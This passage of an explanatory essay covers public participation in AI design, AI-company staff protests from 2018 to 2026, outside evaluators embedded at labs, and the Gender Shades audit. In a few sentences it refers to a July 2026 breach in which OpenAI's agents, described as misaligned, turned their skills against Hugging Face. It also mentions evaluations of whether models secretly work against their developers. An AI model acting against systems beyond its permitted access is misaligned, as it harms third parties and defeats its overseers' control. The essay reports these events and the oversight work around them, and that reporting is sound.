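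Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which solvers searched 2,000 points for the highest value. There were 6,840 possible solvers, each with a different list of three step lengths, and a team of ten random solvers beat a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result, but when she picked teams for the greatest possible variety, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If variety had caused the random teams' success, more of it should have helped. She credited randomness instead, which often improves search algorithms. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, was less critical, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

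Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. When Romaniega let one member of the varied team make one solution worse and let a disagreement end the search, the abler team won. The original model also assumes that all solvers rank the solutions in the same way. This assumption matters for the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of the theorem to support choosing representatives by lot. It also matters for AI, because people often disagree about what a good AI system would do.

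The theorem also concerns diversity in ways of thinking. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, which announced the research, explained that diversity here did not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age. Studies of real teams would have to show whether a team of mixed backgrounds also thinks in more varied ways. In Romaniega's example, solver 2 is worse than solver 1 on average but can take the one step that solver 1 can't. That is a good reason to put a caseworker on a team of engineers, and it is the same reason the knowledge argument gives.

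### The right to a say

Wielinga and Buijsman base the third argument on how people ought to treat one another. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable influence in return. A search engine or social media feed shapes what millions of people read, and its users have almost no control over it. The same is true of algorithms that a public agency uses on citizens if civil servants introduced them without a decision by elected politicians, as has happened in Dutch municipalities.

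Wielinga and Buijsman add evidence that people judge a procedure partly by how it treats them. In an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think the division was fairer, but letting them discuss and change it did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that being heard matters, but they admit that participants may simply have seen that the algorithm's division was already the best available. If consultation makes people feel better about a decision even when it stays the same, a company can also win acceptance by consulting them and then carrying on as planned.

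In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) compare developer-controlled participation to life under a benevolent dictator, whose subjects may live well but have no guarantee that he will treat them well tomorrow. People who join a design process at a developer's invitation are in a milder version of that position, because the developer chooses whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop. They need what Maas and Moreno Inglés call "participation teeth", meaning rules that the developer cannot set aside.

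### Himmelreich's objections and the replies

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes a lot of resources and burdens people unevenly. The people with most reason to complain about a system often lack the time, money and freedom to organise, so participants are likely to be better off. Participation also overlaps with existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. Finally, he thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt these calls. If a police force discriminates, for example, a public panel on its software does not change the force itself, and the panel may overlook wrongs that most of its members never experience.

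Himmelreich also denies that AI needs democratic approval of its own. As Maas and Moreno Inglés describe his argument, participation could be worth the effort where a system coerces people, pervades their lives or draws them into a shared scheme of cooperation. A court or welfare office may do these things, but it did them before it used AI. He would therefore put the effort into making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

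Two replies appeared at the 2024 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because medicine, banking and the courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody can opt out. They also reject the argument that the institution is to blame rather than the software, since designers build values into a system when they decide, for instance, what counts as a fair result. Wielinga and Buijsman add that social media networks could not have such pervasive effects without their algorithms. To address the uneven burden of participation, they suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who are too ill to take part.

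The argument about opting out supports public control of AI, but Himmelreich's reformed agencies could provide that without involving more people in development. Nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid, yet most countries leave it to companies and regulators and do not ask households to help design it. The Dutch example answers Himmelreich better, because the elected institutions he relies on never made the decision in that case.

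The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Maas and Moreno Inglés want to involve only representatives of the affected groups, not everyone. They propose that the law require each design team to include an independent person who would do a regulator's job from within the team. This person would be trained to suggest whom to include and to check what the developers do with participants' answers. Participants could then contest the result. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

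### Participation as unpaid work or publicity

Some critics of participation want more of it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which a company uses the language of inclusion to make an unchanged project look better. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, summarise the three forms that Sloane and colleagues distinguish:

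- **Participation as work:** people's data or labour improves a system, sometimes without their consent or any payment.
- **Participation as consultation:** a company runs a one-off focus group to collect preferences.
- **Participation as justice:** a community has a lasting relationship with the developer, benefits from it, and helps to decide whether to build the system at all.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning chatbots, shows how little say participants in AI development can have. Contract workers compare two answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and rewards the chatbot for answers that this model rates highly. Thousands of people may influence the chatbot this way, but the developer sets the standard and the workers only rank answers, so Suresh and colleagues class the practice as consultation.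 Bondre goes further and objects when companies present data labelling and content moderation, often badly paid work in poorer countries, as community engagement.

Wielinga and Buijsman describe a subtler problem, which philosophers call epistemic exploitation, in which the people a system has harmed end up repairing it while its owner keeps the profit. It is like expecting wheelchair users to train as architects because architects keep designing buildings that wheelchair users can't enter. Paying participants would make this fairer, but they still wouldn't know whether the company would act on their advice.

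One simple check, based on Sloane and colleagues' distinction, is whether participants could have stopped the project. Bondre doubts that many could, because funding and timetables are usually set on the assumption that a team will deliver something.

### Three layers for models that affect everyone

An agency can identify the people a child-welfare algorithm affects, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't list everyone it will affect. Suresh and colleagues call the resulting limit on how far affected communities can shape such a model a "participatory ceiling". They reviewed existing efforts and found that these transferred little power. Even Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which drew rules for a model from a public vote, had low stakes in their view, because participants had no guarantee about how their votes would change the model. Ovadya, Redman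 and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, are more hopeful. They treat the same exercise as a first step and propose a scale of "Democracy Levels" to measure further progress.

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation to where the affected people are easier to identify. They describe three layers, using terms from carpentry. The foundation is the general model. Above it is the subfloor, a set of shared tools, rules and governance for one field, such as reproductive health. The surface is a particular application, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Patients and clinicians could decide at the subfloor which mistakes are most dangerous and how to test for them, and every fertility chatbot could then use those tests. At the surface, the patients of one clinic could decide whether they wanted the chatbot.

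The paper uses clinical care, financial services and journalism as examples, but it does not report a trial. Its main weakness, which Suresh and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that a model adapted for medicine inherits faults from the general model beneath it, and the people at the subfloor can't repair those faults.

The problem is worse for advanced AI risk. The skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face came from the foundation layer, and no panel of patients or journalists would have had any control over them. Participation is easiest in the layers where harms are local, which leaves the developer to handle the most general dangers. The stronger public agencies that Himmelreich prefers are better suited to those dangers, because a catastrophe would affect everyone and a panel cannot include everyone.

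### Whose concerns define AI safety

Which people count as affected by AI depends on which harms are considered. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, joined by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, replied to this way of thinking in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* They argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and proposed a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions that build and use it. They also noted that companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with present harms.

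People who prioritize extreme risks can answer that an AI system nobody controls would hurt everyone, including the groups that current systems harm most. They can add that finding a hidden goal in a neural network takes technical skill, which involving a broader range of people does not supply.

The July 2026 breach partly supports each side. The agents' misalignment was the kind of failure that technical researchers had predicted, but the way OpenAI's staff set up and monitored the test also played a part, which an agenda that covered only the model would have left out. The remaining disagreement is partly about values, because measurement cannot determine how to weigh a harm that some people suffer today against an uncertain harm to everyone later.

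### Which claims could be tested

Several of the claims are predictions that researchers could check, but an experiment cannot establish that people have a right to a say in AI development.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people notice faults that developers miss | Developers, affected people and hired specialists each review a system before release; researchers then see who predicted the faults that appear | Specialists find just as many |
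| Outsiders make a group's estimates more accurate | Mixed groups and developer-only groups of equal size estimate a model's failure rate, which researchers then measure | Mixed groups do no better |
| Being heard makes a decision seem fairer | Researchers assign people at random to give advice that counts, advice that nobody uses, or none | All three groups rate the decision alike |
| Companies consult people mainly for publicity | Researchers compare a developer's plans before and after consultation | Plans often change in the way participants asked |
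| Participation favours people with time and money | Organisers offer pay to some invited people, chosen at random, and not to others | Both groups resemble the affected population |

The third test could also make Sloane and colleagues' worry about publicity more serious. If advice that nobody uses raises acceptance as much as advice that is used, a company could ignore the advice and gain the same acceptance. Most of these tests need a company's help, because developers seldom publish their plans before a consultation or their estimates before a release. A developer that was consulting people only for show would have the least reason to share them.

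## What happened when engineers protested: cases from 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, staff at Google, OpenAI and other AI developers have protested against company plans without waiting to be consulted, through open letters, strikes, sit-ins and resignations. Some got what they wanted, and Google dismissed about fifty people over one protest. The cases below cover the protesters' demands, their numbers, the company's response and any other pressures on the company to meet those demands. Proportions of Google's staff are based on the quarterly headcounts published by its parent company, Alphabet.

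### Google and KAIST, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. Belfield counts 3,000 signatures in April. The petition eventually drew about 4,000, and at least 12 people resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees, so between 3.5% and 4.7% signed. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The contract ran out in March 2019, and Palantir, a data company with many military clients, took over the work.

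The concession probably cost Google more than the contract's face value, which The Next Web puts at a few million dollars. In 2018 The Intercept reported on leaked emails in which Google's sales staff expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. That October, Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. It said that the work might conflict with its new principles and that it lacked some of the certifications it needed. The missing certifications could have ended the bid even without a protest.

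Project Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China that Google developed in secret until The Intercept exposed it in August 2018. About 1,400 employees, or 1.6% of the staff, signed an internal letter asking for an ethics review and enough information to know what they were building. In November, several hundred signed a public demand that Google cancel the project. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended it. By then, Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called for its cancellation, and Google's own privacy staff had objected to how the team collected data on Chinese searches. It is also unclear whether the Chinese government would have let the product launch. Two employees who circulated the August letter already doubted protest as a method, calling it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an email that Belfield quotes.

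The boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research university, came from outside the institution. In 2018, KAIST opened a centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. That April, 50 AI researchers from other universities pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. He made the promise within days, and the researchers called off the boycott. He also denied that KAIST had ever planned such weapons. If that was true, the boycott obtained a public commitment but did not change any research.

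The largest protest of 2018 was over Google's handling of sexual harassment rather than a product. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day. That number equals about a fifth of Alphabet's headcount, but the headcount excludes contractors, so the true share of the workforce was lower. Google then stopped requiring full-time employees to take harassment complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Microsoft and Uber had already made the same change, which made it easier for Google to follow.

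### OpenAI and Project Nimbus, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days most of the staff had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign, and the number of signers passed 700 out of about 770 employees. They said they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

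The staff were in a very strong position, because almost all of them had signed and a company with enough money and computers to continue the work had promised to hire them all. They also had allies and financial interests that protesters usually lack. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back, and many employees expected to sell shares in a deal that his removal put at risk. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had reportedly helped to remove Altman, changed sides. The letter is the clearest victory for staff in this history, and it weakened the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

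On 16 April 2024, employees in the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They demanded that Google drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of the protesters. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the campaign's count, about 50 in all, roughly 0.03% of its staff. The company said the protesters had blocked colleagues from working, while the campaigners said some of those dismissed had taken no part. Google kept the contract. Israeli officials had said in 2021 that its terms stop the suppliers from withdrawing under boycott pressure, so a larger protest might have failed too.

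"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, had only 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
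- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

In May the news site Vox revealed that employees leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 13, had refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements. Kokotajlo's resignation and Vox's reporting brought about this change before the letter was published, and the signatories then used the letter to turn the case into a general demand.

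### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

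In February about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's position. They made up about 0.4% of Google's staff and probably a few per cent of OpenAI's. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours of the action against Anthropic, and listed three uses it said it would not allow. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The employees and customers objected at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

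In late April, while Google was still negotiating, more than 580 of its employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not see what its models were doing on a classified network, or stop uses it had forbidden, because such a network has no connection to the outside world. About a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. More than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate internal letter opposing the use of their research for weapons.

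Google signed within days. Its agreement states that the technology "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought that Google would also have to remove safety filters at the government's request. The company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. By 4 May about 1,000 employees had signed the letter, according to one DeepMind researcher, which is only 0.5% of the staff.

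### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and asked no company to slow down at that point, though newspapers often described the statement as a call to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

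The number of signatures rose for about ten weeks:

| Date | Signatures | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | The Next Web |
| 29 July | 1,171 | The statement's website |
| 12 August | 1,376 | Deseret News |
| By early October | 1,386 | Jasmine Wang, a signatory |

The launch figure comes from The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. At least a quarter of the people on the August list were anonymous (Deseret News, 2026). Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, in a post quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. The share would change a good deal under a different definition of frontier staff.

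The signatories were also unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not reply in time, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

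A protest statement puts little pressure on company leaders who have signed it themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said: "It is their company. They could just stop." The statement's explanation is that each company is under competitive pressure. The economist Christian Catalini raised the objection about China. The call for an international effort is meant to address that objection, but the statement doesn't specify what a deal would contain. Other critics suspected that large developers wanted rules that would keep smaller ones out, and the statement is too short to confirm or refute this. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, had a more modest aim. He signed to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for it without waiting for the government.

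The statement was only one of the pressures behind what happened over the next two months. The Hugging Face breach had become public a week earlier, and Altman said in an interview that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. In August the company held back its largest planned run of one kind of training while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was "not a pause on all research". The company restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the state legislators behind three frontier AI laws called on the developers to agree immediately on a joint pacing framework.

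On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The first was the only step a company could take alone and the only one that did not require it to slow down. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators whatever its rivals did. On the day the essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment and give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

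### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company confirmed the dismissals, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three warned that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues, and urged the company to keep working with outside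 researchers and preserve its ability to monitor what its models are doing.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns. It did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. Balesni had also predicted, in a post described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

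OpenAI had already done something similar in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon reported. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on how to control future superhuman systems, later said that he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. Companies have to protect their secrets, but safety researchers also have to show outsiders enough to get useful criticism. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, when the rules on sharing are vague, employees cannot know beforehand what they may share, and the cautious choice is to say nothing.

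### What the evaluator pledges had delivered by December

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They wanted outside evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depended on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company they evaluated. They also wanted each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

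Anthropic was the first to deliver, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the final terms look like the result of hard bargaining.

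Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators examine one narrow question and need approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the analogy is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic selected METR and could end the agreement, while a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiners.

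OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a test of its monitoring is planned |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of finished models |
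| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These tasks are serious, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo's team of six has four months, so it would finish in about March 2027 if it started at once. Unless it involves OpenAI first, it may hold substantive conversations only with employees the company has approved. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI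 answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's part looked like contract work, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule on other business. The comparison with Anthropic supports his view of the pledge, since by December Anthropic had given one organisation nearly employee-like access, while OpenAI had opened selected projects to four.

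OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones limits the speed of training. Evaluators could still provide the verification that an agreement on pacing would need.

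### Quitting or staying

A researcher at Anthropic resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV named him as Jacob Coxon and reported that he left before he fully owned his shares. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision and that lawmakers noticed it. People who work on AI and worry about it have long argued over whether someone like him does more good by leaving or staying.

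Those who favour leaving point out that a researcher inside a frontier developer helps it to go faster, even if only by making its products safe enough to sell. Someone who has left can also speak more freely, unless they are bound by a confidentiality agreement. A resignation is more believable than a signature on a letter because few people would give up valuable shares for a danger they did not believe in. Kokotajlo's case in 2024 is the best evidence that one departure can change a company's behaviour, and it worked because he refused the agreement that would have kept him quiet.

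The case for staying rests on access. Korbak could help METR reconstruct the July breach because he worked at OpenAI and knew its systems. Von Arx says employees help outside evaluators find their blind spots, which becomes harder if the worried employees have left. The company will also replace anyone who leaves, perhaps with somebody less worried. Hirschman's point about exit and voice applies because each departure makes the remaining critics easier to outvote.

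Most of the disagreement about whether to leave or stay concerns three facts about a particular job: how much the work speeds up the company's models, how easily the company could replace the person, and whether managers ever change a decision because of what that person tells them. A specialist in training large models whom managers ignore has a strong case for leaving, while a researcher who looks for hidden goals in models and can influence the chief scientist has a strong case for staying. It also matters where the person goes next. Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024, publicly criticising its priorities, and then joined Anthropic. He later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A move like his transfers skill from one developer to another, so it may improve safety at the second company without slowing the race.

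Quitting may be more common than the famous cases suggest. In a small British survey from 2019, which Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Most of them presumably left without a public statement, and their employers may never have learned why. If so, the resignations put no pressure on those employers.

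### Why Maven succeeded and the 2026 letter failed

The table collects the cases. The last column lists explanations that have nothing to do with the protesters' own strength.

| Case | Demand | Number (share of staff) | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a drone-video contract | 3,000–4,000 (3.5–4.7%) | Google let it lapse | Small contract |
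| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | Ethics review, then cancellation | About 1,400 (1.6%) | Google ended it by July 2019 | US politicians; privacy staff; Chinese approval |
| KAIST, 2018 | No autonomous weapons | 50 outsiders | KAIST promised | KAIST may never have planned them |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Better handling of harassment | 20,000 (up to 21%) | End of forced arbitration for full-time staff | Other companies had already done it |
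| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Reinstate Altman | Over 700 (over 90%) | Altman returned | Microsoft's offer; investors |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Drop a contract with Israel | About 50 dismissed (0.03%) | Google kept it | Contract terms |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Freedom to report risks | 13, of whom 5 were current staff | OpenAI had already dropped one restriction | Press report |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Back Anthropic's limits on military use | About 900 (0.4% of Google) | Both companies signed; OpenAI promised changes | Customer boycott |
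| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | 580 to about 1,000 (0.3–0.5%) | Google signed | Risk of Pentagon retaliation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government support for pacing tools | 1,134 to 1,386 (perhaps 8–10%) | Two companies endorsed it; evaluator pledges followed | Hugging Face breach |

In the Maven protest and the April 2026 letter, the company, the customer and the objection were almost the same. Both times a rival was ready to do the work, Palantir in 2018 and OpenAI or xAI in 2026, so that cannot explain why the results differed.

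The share of staff who signed fell roughly tenfold, partly because protest had become harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to *Fortune* said that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because management had never clearly announced it. Layoffs had also made staff more cautious, and managers hoped that AI could replace some engineers. All of this fits Belfield's bargaining-power explanation.

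Google also had more to lose by giving in to staff in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it gave up a small contract and the prospect of a larger one. In 2026 it would have given up its place in a market worth billions of dollars, and the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for a refusal. Belfield's conditions for success cover the losses staff can impose on a company that rejects their demands, but not what the company loses by accepting them. Even if the April letter had drawn 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations, it might have failed.

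Politics had changed too. Belfield expected experts to lose influence once political parties had taken sides, and by 2026 the US government was punishing a company for its limits on military AI. In February 2025, Google had removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Employees were now asking the company to restore a rule it had recently dropped, whereas in 2018 it had no such rule.

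All of these conditions changed between 2018 and 2026, so the two cases alone cannot show which mattered most. OpenAI faced the same government as Google in the same months and had as much to fear from the Pentagon, but it apologised and promised changes after customers boycotted ChatGPT. Google's deal drew less public attention, and Google conceded nothing. This gives some support to Belfield's claim that companies which depend on the public's goodwill are easier to influence, though OpenAI had also embarrassed itself by backing Anthropic's limits just before signing its own contract.

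The other explanation, that employees succeed because they are recognised experts, fits these cases less well. It predicts wins on technical questions, but the April letter failed even though it made a technical argument and had senior researchers behind it. The walkout over harassment won something without needing any expertise. The KAIST boycott is the best case for expertise, since the signatories did not work there and had no labour to withhold, but they could withhold collaboration, which a university also needs. Contractors joined the walkout too, but the gains went to full-time employees, as one would expect if bargaining power decided the result.

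### What famous cases leave out

People tend to remember the protests that led a company to back down or dismiss someone, and forget the letters that managers ignored. Belfield mentions three of these letters from 2018 in a single sentence: staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce objected to their companies' work for US immigration agencies. Salesforce employees asked the company to drop its contract with Customs and Border Protection. Microsoft and Salesforce kept their contracts. Amazon carried on too, and paused police use of its facial recognition only in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Letters in 2018 worked about half the time if these three are counted with Maven, Dragonfly and KAIST, and leaving them out makes it look as if letters usually worked. In most of the successes, the companies also had reasons of their own to change course.

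Collective Action in Tech, a public archive by researchers including Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, is the best available corrective to a focus on famous protests. It lists hundreds of strikes, petitions and other actions by technology workers, including many little-known ones by warehouse staff, drivers and contractors. It is a poor basis for estimating how often protests succeed, though. An action generally has to leave a public trace to be included, so internal petitions that nobody leaked will be missing, and a record that a protest took place gives little evidence of whether the protest changed the company's mind.

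Some successes also go unrecorded, because the company never bids for the contract. According to Nolan, Google was wary of defence work for years after Maven. During that time managers may have dropped proposals because they expected staff to object. But the effect wore off, and Google joined a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, four and a half years after it gave way on Maven. It dropped its promise not to build weapons just over two years later.

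## What happened when citizens and outside critics applied pressure

People outside an AI company cannot withhold their labour, so they have to influence it through its reputation, its customers, the law or the land it builds on. Usually no one can tell what the company would have done without this pressure. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from facial analysis software, where researchers tested products from companies that an audit had named and from companies it had not.

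### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. In May 2017 they ran products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of members of parliament, a set they had balanced by sex and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017 and published it, with the companies' names, in February 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

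Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
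| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after it received the paper and the other two after about six months. IBM's release came so soon that the company may have started work before the paper arrived. There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can calculate how much they improved over the same period. Even so, Amazon's gap in 2018 was about as wide as those of IBM and Face++ before the audit, as one would expect if publicity had caused much of the named companies' improvement.

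The companies also had little reason to resist, because fixing the fault made their products more accurate overall and each knew its competitors were on the same list. A developer that delays a model to test it longer has neither advantage.

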